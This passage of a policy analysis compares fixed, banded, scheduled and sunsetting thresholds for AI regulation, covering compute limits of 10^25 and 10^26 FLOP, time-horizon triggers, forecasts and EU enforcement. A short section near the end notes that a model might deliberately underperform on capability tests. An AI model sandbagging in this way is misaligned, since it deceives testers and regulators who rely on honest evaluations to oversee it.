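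These limits are therefore less fixed than a number in a statute. Scher and colleagues call them guesses that need further study, and think a real treaty might leave such details out of its main text. The technical body could also exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the 10^24 limit.

### Other arguments for a fixed number

The simplest advantage of a fixed number is predictability. Training a frontier model takes long planning, and a developer can plan around a number that only a new statute can change. Arnold and Bernardo list the fear of large or surprising changes among the main barriers to updating, though they think regular reviews on a known timetable would reduce that fear.

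A fixed threshold gives developers less certainty when it is set in hours than when it is set in compute, because a developer may know the number of hours and still not know whether its model will exceed it.

A number in a statute also has more democratic authority. *Legal Considerations* argues that the effort of passing a statute brings legitimacy and legal resilience, since some challenges that could defeat an agency's definition in court can't be brought against a statute. This matters most for a cap, which can keep a finished product off the market. The usual reply is that a legislature can expressly give an agency the power to set the number. Another is that legislators who vote for a 40-hour trigger in order to audit five leading companies haven't really endorsed auditing fifty companies under the same number three years later.

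A fixed number may also be less exposed to lobbying, because companies cannot reopen the question at every agency review. But they can still lobby the legislature before it votes. After critics argued that California's SB 1047 would stifle innovation, legislators amended the bill repeatedly. They removed a provision covering models that performed as well as those above the compute threshold, and added the $100 million cost threshold, which could only narrow the bill's coverage. Once a statute passes, a weak number is as hard to amend as a strict one.

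### Other arguments against a fixed number

The first number is always partly a guess, since nobody has shown that harm begins at any particular number of hours. An agency would have to guess too, but it could correct a mistake more easily than a legislature could.

At the recent rate of growth, a threshold set twice as high as it should be takes effect only 3.6 months late. That delay matters little for a reporting duty but a great deal for a cap, because a company could release a dangerous model in those months. If the company had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it could not take the model back.

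A larger problem is that statutes are slow to amend. At the same rate, the horizon grows about a hundredfold during the two years of a US Congress. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it grows elevenfold.

The US alternative minimum tax shows how a legislature copes with a number it failed to index. Congress introduced its predecessor in 1969 to ensure that people with high incomes paid at least some tax, and at first it affected only a few very high earners (Utah State University Extension, *Alternative Minimum Tax*, 2025). In 1981, Congress tied parts of the regular income tax to inflation but left out the minimum tax. The Tax Policy Center's *The Individual Alternative Minimum Tax* projected that more than 27 million people would owe it in 2010 without a change in the law, partly because the minimum tax was not indexed and partly because Congress had cut the regular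 tax. For 2012, the Congressional Research Service (2012) put the figure at roughly 34 million.

Congress repeatedly prevented this with temporary relief. The Congressional Research Service counts eight adjustments between 1999 and 2010, before the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012 added permanent indexing for inflation. In 2013, 3.9 million people paid the tax. Legislators can evidently keep updating an outdated number if enough voters would suffer otherwise, but they took three decades to fix the underlying problem. Inflation was also mostly only a few per cent a year. Congress made an adjustment every 18 months on average, and a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 32-fold in that time.

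A fixed number is likely to face more political pressure as it covers more companies. Opponents of a trigger could then use small developers' complaints to attack the whole law, including the duties on the largest developers. Congress narrowed the tax again but kept it, which suggests a milder outcome. However, there are far fewer AI developers than taxpayers, and some have much more money at stake. Under a cap, the pressure could also begin before any company crosses the number, because the leading company would have the most to lose.

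### Several bands with different duties

A legislature can avoid relying on one number by writing several into the statute. Developers might have to notify the regulator when a model's time horizon exceeds eight hours, commission outside tests above 40 hours and obtain a licence above 167. The higher thresholds would still be unreached when frontier models first passed eight hours. At the recent rate, time horizons would grow from eight hours to 167 in about 16 months, or 4.4 doublings.

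Treaty proposals already use bands of this kind. Besides the MIRI draft, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The bands go out of date at different speeds. Many models will soon be in the lowest band, so its duties have to be easy enough for the regulator to apply to everyone. The highest band may begin at a task length that nobody can yet measure.

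### Steps dated in advance

A statute can also list future numbers and the dates they take effect. SB 1047 included a simple version of this, under which a state agency would have set the compute threshold starting in 2027. If the agency had not adopted one by then, the original threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in force until it did.

The legislature has to guess how fast the frontier's time horizon will grow if it sets a trigger in hours. The table shows a hypothetical schedule of triggers that rises tenfold each year, alongside the frontier's horizon if it grows from 40 hours in November 2026.

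| From | Trigger | Frontier if it doubles every 3.6 months | Frontier if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 40 hours | 59 hours | 49 hours |
| January 2028 | 400 hours | 590 hours | 160 hours |
| January 2029 | 4,000 hours | 6,000 hours | 525 hours |

At the faster rate, the trigger stays at about two thirds of the frontier and still selects leading models. At the slower rate, it covers no model in January 2028, and the gap between the trigger and the frontier is wider a year later. A schedule based on slow growth would cover too many models if growth stayed fast, but that is usually the safer mistake because the leading models remain covered.

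Scheduled increases make little sense for a cap tied to a danger, unless the legislature expects safety measures to improve by a known date. Scheduled decreases could be useful for a compute cap. If algorithms continued to become three times as efficient each year, cutting a limit of 10^24 operations to a third each year would keep it at roughly the same level of capability.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which forces a fresh vote on the number. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, combines a sunset clause with a fixed compute threshold. Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

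The bill also lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the covered models, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Congress would get the department's expertise and keep the final decision, but any change would need the same votes as an ordinary statute.

A seven-year expiry period is far too long for a threshold set in hours. The horizon would grow about 4,000-fold in that time if it doubled every seven months, and about ten-million-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months. The clause would have to expire about every two years at the slower rate, and every year at the faster one, to force a vote after each tenfold increase.

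Frequent expiry is risky for a cap because the ban would end if legislators did nothing. Opponents would only need to block a renewal, which is usually easier than passing a repeal. A legislature could avoid this by making the cap permanent and having any increase revert to the old number unless legislators confirmed it. A lapse does less damage to a trigger, since the regulator would lose information and a duty on developers would end, but no banned model would become legal.

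## How the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds aged

Lawmakers have more experience with fixed thresholds for training compute than for time horizons. In late 2023, the European Union settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training) and the United States on 10^26. The largest training run of that year, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by Kumar and Manning's figures, which is five times the EU threshold and half the American one. The EU threshold therefore covered some models from the start, while the American one covered no model yet released.

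### What each number was meant to catch

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold.

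The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities tracks the most advanced models, but its 10^25 FLOP threshold does not. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write that the EU probably chose 10^25 to match the most advanced models at the time of drafting. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the world's best in 2023 and quite ordinary by 2026, but the law would still presume that it matched the most advanced models.

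President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a compute threshold for models that did not exist yet. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls it the first living example of such a threshold. The order targeted models that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, where a much smaller model might be dangerous.

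The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order's revocation in January 2025. The Biden administration had used it again in its last days to define "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025. California's vetoed SB 1047 had used it too. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, enacted that December, both use 10^26 in their definitions of a frontier model. Both laws address catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, and SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

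| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Tell the government about the model and share safety test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
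| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025 |

All four are triggers, and the EU's carries the strongest enforcement powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the Commission can also demand access to a model or require its withdrawal from the market.

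### When models crossed the lines

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) draws on the research group's database of notable models. The first model in the database with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after the executive order ended. No model in the database therefore crossed the order's general threshold while the order was in force. The order may still have produced reports, because it also applied to companies that intended to train a model above the threshold.

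Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in April 2025, four months before providers had to comply, and two above 10^26. Epoch AI's list of public models at or above 10^25 later reached 33.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, about 19 months after Gemini Ultra, and used ten times as much compute. Over that period, the EU's threshold went from a fifth of the largest run to a fiftieth, and the American threshold went from double the largest run to a fifth of it.

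These counts rest on estimates, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to work it out. One uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

The other uses the model's design. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its tokens are the pieces of text it learns from:

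training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below a more detailed calculation. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. When a developer has published too little for either method, Epoch AI infers the compute less directly, from the model's benchmark scores.

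A twofold error could put a model with a true figure of 7 × 10^25 FLOP on either side of 10^26. Time horizon measurements are far less precise than that. The top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the bottom. Regulators also have access to the developer's records, so they should be able to estimate compute more accurately than outside researchers.

However, the compute that legally counts toward a model's total can be higher than the published estimate. *The role of compute thresholds* points out that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a large body of general data. The EU also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by other AI models. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training.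 At that share, a model listed at 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training alone would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold.

### How forecasters estimated the counts

Clark saw the problem early by estimating what training runs at the two thresholds would cost. The calculation assumed Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Each chip would then perform 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations would take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $104 million. A run of 10^25 operations would cost a tenth of that, $10.4 million.

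Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. Clark therefore predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and AI systems than it expected. The thirty or so models above the EU threshold by April 2025 fit the prediction about systems, but they are weaker evidence about companies, since one company can release several models.

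Kumar and Manning made a numerical forecast by dividing up the world's supply of AI compute. Their calculation has four main steps:

1. They projected total compute for AI, growing about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed outside forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical growth in training compute (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. They assigned 40% of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
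3. They assumed that the largest run takes a certain share of the training compute. In 2022 it took about 15%, and in 2020, the year of GPT-3, it took 46%.
4. They spread the compute over models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and counted how many models fell above each line.

In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra. If that pattern holds while the total grows, much of the new compute will go to models far above a fixed threshold. The number of runs that can match the largest one depends on the share of total compute it is assumed to take. If it takes half, at most two runs can be that size, but if it takes 5%, there could be twenty.

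Epoch AI started from the largest training run instead. It projected how much developers would spend on the biggest computing cluster, how much computation a dollar would buy and how long training would last. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the biggest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch then projected the number of notable models, which had grown by 18% a year, and drew each model's size at random from the historical distribution, adjusted for how many developers would be near the frontier.

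In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion for a cluster, and only one or two companies keep up. In the aggressive scenario, the biggest cluster costs about $1 trillion, and more than 50 models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run.

Erben and colleagues gave by far the widest forecast range. They extended two curves fitted to Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

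| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | – | 25 to 2,007 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

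Neither end of the JRC study's range is much use to a regulator. The low end, 25, is below the roughly 30 models that Kumar and Manning had already counted in April 2025. The high end is more than four times the roughly 450 models, of any size, for which Epoch AI's database then had a compute estimate. The range's width mostly reflects how poorly a short, steep series constrains a curve. The other two forecasts are narrower because they account for limits on money, chips and the number of developers.

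Those two forecasts roughly agree. If Epoch AI's median count grows at a constant rate from 30 at the start of 2027 to 235 three years later, it reaches about 120 at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's interval. Both teams used the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

The database also leaves out models that aren't notable. Notable models include those that are widely cited or cost a lot to train. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. Fewer models are missing near the frontier, so the omissions should affect the forecasts for 10^26 FLOP less at first, and more as the frontier moves further beyond that threshold.

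The number of models above a threshold can also differ from the number the law covers. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because they share a training run, but a regulator might count them as two. Kumar and Manning note that some models are available only outside the EU, and that the Act may not cover image and video generators. However, it could cover companies that modify someone else's model.

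There are signs that growth in the largest training runs has slowed since these forecasts. If the largest run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year after Grok 4, somebody would have trained a model with about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies were putting much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to larger runs, and that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If companies are delaying larger runs, fewer models than forecast will cross 10^26. If they have instead stopped disclosing their training compute, the public count will be too low, but the number of models that trigger legal duties will keep rising.

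The slowdown matters much less for the 10^25 threshold, since developers can cross it with a training run one fiftieth the size of Grok 4's. In April, Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) reported that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months.

### The advice to raise the EU threshold

Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 would catch too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also worried about the regulator's limited staff and the burden on smaller developers and research institutions. The Commission is not bound to follow their advice.

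The concern about staff proved realistic. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. If there are 165 models at the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning centrally estimate, a unit of the same size would have between four and five models per person.

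Whether the EU should raise the threshold depends on its aim. The threshold should rise as training runs grow if the aim is to learn what is coming from the leading developers, but fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to cover every model with a certain capability. Erben and colleagues put this question to policymakers without answering it, but their recommendation fits the first aim. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that could bring in many older models, and would instead rely on the Commission's power to designate individual models.

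A single increase to 10^26 FLOP would not have lasted long. Epoch AI's median forecast is about 10 models above 10^26 at the start of 2026 and 30 a year later. At a steady rate, the count would pass 20, the top of the JRC study's target, around August 2026, the month enforcement began. When the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets about 18 months of growth. For a threshold in hours, a tenfold increase would offset only a year of growth at the pace METR measured in 2026.

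Erben and colleagues expected this and also proposed a review twice a year. They admitted they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before models trained specifically for reasoning appeared.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who favoured revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without a new law, and planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. It preferred to keep the update separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

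The review then slipped into 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed it among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act that summer, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and this appears not to have changed since.

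The Commission therefore began enforcing the 10^25 threshold about a year after its own research centre's outside experts had advised raising it. Like the US Treasury with its $10,000 reporting threshold, the Commission had the power to update the number but didn't. The delay doesn't show that the threshold missed dangerous models, since any model above 10^26 is also above 10^25.

### Identifying large developers

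Although 10^25 FLOP no longer singles out the most advanced models, compute thresholds still separate large developers from small ones reasonably well. *The role of compute thresholds* explains that training at this scale needs specialised chips and costs millions of dollars, which keeps small companies, universities and individual researchers out of scope. The growing number of models above the threshold doesn't change this much, because one company can train several of them. Erben and colleagues found that frontier development remained concentrated among a few well-resourced organisations.

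The 10^26 FLOP threshold has always been better than the 10^25 threshold at singling out developers with large budgets. By Clark's figures, crossing 10^26 FLOP in 2024 cost about $104 million, close to the $100 million that SB 1047 set as a separate cost threshold. Crossing 10^25 FLOP cost $10.4 million, which many companies could already afford.

This advantage will fade too, though more slowly. If chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year, a rate that Kumar and Manning cite, and renting one still costs $2 an hour, the $104 million run of 2024 would cost about $38 million in 2026 and around $10 million by late 2028. The 10^26 threshold would then separate large developers from small ones no better than 10^25 did when Clark wrote. If frontier training compute grew 4.6-fold a year, it would increase about a thousandfold over the same four and a half years.

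SB 53 partly avoids the problem by adding a revenue test, which cheaper chips do not weaken. A legislature that set its threshold in hours would need such a test more than one that set it in compute. The cost of building a model with a 40-hour time horizon is not fixed, and once cheaper models reach that horizon, a regulator could no longer tell from the number alone whether the developer is a large company or a start-up.

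## How capability thresholds and compute thresholds drift

A fixed threshold drifts when its effect changes while its number stays the same. Coverage drift is a change in how many models exceed the threshold. Capability drift is a change in what a model at the threshold can do. Danger drift is a change in how much harm that capability can cause, given existing defences.

The number of models above a compute threshold, the capability of a model at the threshold, and the danger a model poses can each change without the others. If ten more companies copied a model above the threshold, more models would exceed it, but none would be more capable than the original. If a better training method got more out of the same computation, a model at the threshold would be more capable, even if no additional model crossed it. If software companies repaired the flaws that a model can exploit, the same model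 would become less dangerous.

| What drifts | Fixed compute threshold | Fixed threshold in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Grows as budgets rise and chips get cheaper | Grows for the same reasons, and also as training methods improve |
| Capability at the threshold | Rises as methods improve | Stays the same on the tasks measured |
| Danger at the threshold | Rises with capability, unless defences improve faster | Can rise or fall |

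A compute threshold can therefore cover too many models and too few at the same time. Many models above it have become ordinary, while developers learn to match models it used to cover with less compute than the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models but also more of the capable ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call this a possible regulatory dilemma. A threshold in hours avoids it by treating equally capable models the same, however much compute their developers used.

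### Why the same capability takes less compute each year

Researchers express the gains from better algorithms and training data as effective compute, the amount of computation that would have produced the same model with older methods:

effective compute = training compute × g^t

Here g is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the number of years since the comparison date.

The estimate that MIRI cited for its draft treaty puts g at about 3, but other estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews several, including one from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. That study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold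 a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher figure. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and related capability to training compute with this formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The value k describes how much capability grows with compute alone. The researchers estimated it by comparing models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share the same training methods. The value b describes the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, that is about sixfold a year. The result is sensitive to k, and estimates of this factor based on the three families ranged from 1 to 50. When the researchers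 followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each capability level with the least compute. The table shows what each rate would mean for the 10^26 threshold that President Biden's order set in late 2023.

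| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed in late 2026 for what took 10^26 in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Study of 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 5 × 10^24 |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 2 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 5 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold | 1 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 5 × 10^20 |

The last row implies a 200,000-fold saving over three years, which is hard to believe. MIRI's figure also depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels. But under all the central estimates, a developer could now match the kind of model the order was written for and stay below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

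Efficiency gains may not be steady or equal for all models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found large gains over the past decade for models near the frontier, but a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for very small models trained with 10^16 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the gain at 2023's level of compute came from replacing an older network design with the transformer, which most language models now use. A schedule that lowered a compute threshold by the same proportion every year could therefore be too strict for several years and then suddenly too lax.

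### Distillation, later training and computation during use

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one, which can produce a powerful model with a fraction of the computation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that New York's RAISE Act covers models distilled from a model above its thresholds, while California's SB 53 does not address distillation.

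For the EU, Erben and colleagues suggest counting the compute used to run the larger "teacher" model during distillation, but not the compute used to train it. Suppose a teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to run it and 5 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on its outputs. The smaller model's total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although its abilities come from a model trained with 20 times that threshold.

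Reinforcement learning and other training after the main run also add capability with relatively little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which specialised fine-tuning raised a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute.

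Heim and Koessler recommended leaving this later computation out of the legal count because it was small and hard to track. A year later, Heim's study with Erben recommended including any computation that directly changes the final model. Including it makes the count more complete but does little to stop capability drift. If later training adds 20% to a model's compute but improves the model as much as a training run five times as large would have, the legal total still misses most of the gain.

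The training total excludes computation during use, such as when a user lets a model reason for longer or has it try a task several times and keep the best answer. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that such techniques can greatly change a model's risk without adding training compute.

These techniques can also raise a model's time horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 30 hours and a slope of β = 1 in METR's formula would have a horizon of 72 hours if it made two independent attempts at each task and someone could reliably pick out a successful one. With four attempts, its horizon would be 159 hours. Real gains would be smaller, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, and checking a week's work is difficult. Still, a threshold in hours has to specify how many attempts and how much computation the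 model may use in the test.

### Capability drift measured in hours

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scale with METR's time horizons, which makes it possible to express the drift of a compute threshold in hours. They found that the horizon grows in proportion to exp(3.69 × capability). Better methods add about 0.3 points of capability a year when training compute stays the same, so the horizon of new models trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP would roughly triple each year. Across their full range of 0.1 to 0.5 points, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 6 each year.

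A different calculation gives almost the same answer. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more compute accounts for the rest. If frontier horizons grow tenfold a year, better algorithms alone would lengthen them about 2.9-fold a year (10^0.46). The agreement is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation because both calculations rely on METR's measurements.

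If a legislature chose a compute threshold because models at that level had a horizon of ten hours, models at the same level would have a horizon of about 90 hours two years later. The legislature would still require reports on the most expensive models, but could no longer assume that models below the threshold could do only short tasks.

### Coverage drift under a threshold in hours

Training a model that reaches a fixed time horizon gets cheaper over time. Suppose the first model with a 40-hour horizon costs $200 million to train. If the compute needed falls threefold a year and the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a rate Heim and Koessler cite for AI chips, training a model with the same horizon two years later would cost about $11 million. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, it would cost about $3 million.

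Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given capability, and the performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher capability than before. The largest investors can therefore stay ahead even as others catch up with those investors' older models.

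An individual model can also cross the threshold after its release if someone gives it better tools or trains it further. Ho and colleagues' formulas imply that an improvement equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute would multiply the horizon by about 2.7 to 6.4. A model that measured 15 hours at release could therefore reach 41 to 96 hours. Training compute changes only if someone trains the model further, so a regulator can usually record it once. If the threshold is in hours, the regulator has to decide when to test the model again.

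A threshold set in hours keeps its meaning only if the tests stay the same, because changing the task suite can shift the results for existing models. It also does not cover abilities that the tasks leave out, so a model could become much better at persuasion or biology while its time horizon on software tasks hardly changed.

### Danger drift

The same capability can become more or less dangerous over time. Heim and Koessler say this depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, how many people are able and willing to misuse it, and how well society can cope with attacks and failures. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is a serious threat while most software is full of them, but less of a threat once defenders have used similar models to find and repair those flaws.

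Danger can also rise because models become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates how much better algorithms lower prices. It looks at open-weight models, which anyone may run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. It then removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli reports that, for one science benchmark, better algorithms cut costs 3.2-fold each year, and hardware cuts them about 1.3-fold more. At those rates, an attacker who could afford to run 100 copies of a model could run about 1,750 two years later. The model's time horizon would be the same, so a threshold in hours would not reflect the change. Defenders would benefit from the lower price too, and nobody can say in general which side would gain more.

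Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold need not fall faster than efficiency improves, and could fall more slowly if defences get better. This is true only if a given capability never becomes more dangerous. If cheap copies or more numerous attackers made it more dangerous, the threshold would have to fall faster than efficiency improved.

The time available for building defences depends on how quickly other developers catch up. If efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match any given capability about 15 to 25 months after the leader reaches it. Pilz and his co-authors propose using this time to prepare, with the leading developers testing for new risks and sharing what they find.

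### How fast each threshold falls behind the frontier

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. The table compares this rate with the main estimates for time horizons.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 4- to 5-fold | 17 to 20 months |
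| Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Time horizon, doubling every 131 days | 7-fold | 14 months |
| Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | 3.3-fold | 23 months |

If a legislature set both kinds of threshold exactly at today's frontier, the threshold in hours would become outdated before the compute threshold at METR's latest rate, but after it at the older rate. The compute threshold may last longer than the table suggests, because the size of the largest known training run has not increased since mid-2025.

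By Ho and colleagues' formulas, if methods stay the same, ten times more compute lengthens a model's time horizon only about fourfold, and lengthening it tenfold takes about 40 times more compute. A threshold set at a tenth of the longest horizon would therefore probably cover more models than one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

### What a developer knows before training

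The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows it early. Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's knowledge grows during a typical project. The table adds what the developer would know about the model's time horizon at each stage.

| Stage | Timing | Training compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the computing cluster | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough upper limit | Forecast only |
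| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Fairly reliable estimate | Forecast only |
| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks before | Reliable estimate | Forecast only |
| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Known | Measurable |
| After release | – | Unchanged without more training | Can rise with better tools |

A compute threshold lets a regulator require security measures before a large training run begins, which matters if someone might steal the model or it might cause harm inside the company. A threshold based only on the time horizon would take effect too late to address those risks. The developer could forecast the horizon, but if horizons double every 3.6 months, the frontier horizon grows by a factor of 1.5 to 3 during the training run alone.

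Compute thresholds are also harder to evade than capability thresholds. A developer who trains with less compute usually gets a weaker model, but a developer facing a capability test could make the model do badly on purpose. Heim and Koessler add that a model might itself underperform deliberately, and that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. However, even an accurate count of compute may be a poor measure of what the model can do.

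### Compute as a filter and tests as the decision

Heim and Koessler propose using both measures in sequence. A compute threshold acts as a first filter. Developers whose models exceed it have to notify the regulator, test the model and take a few precautions, such as protecting the model from theft. The tests then determine which further safety measures the model needs, and the developer may drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats the compute threshold as a trigger for closer examination.

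The reasoning is that a crude measure should trigger only light duties that the regulator can later lift, while burdensome or permanent duties should depend on a better measure. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. For AI, a law could require notice before any training run above 10^25 FLOP and apply its main duties to models whose measured time horizon then exceeds 40 hours.

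Hooker doubts that compute can do even the first job well. Governments have not explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. For example, at least one model exceeded the executive order's lower threshold for biological models sixfold, but Hooker saw no clear sign that such models were riskier than earlier ones. Hooker also shows that small models increasingly beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. But a developer can use just as much computation on a small model by training it on far more data, so this is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems.

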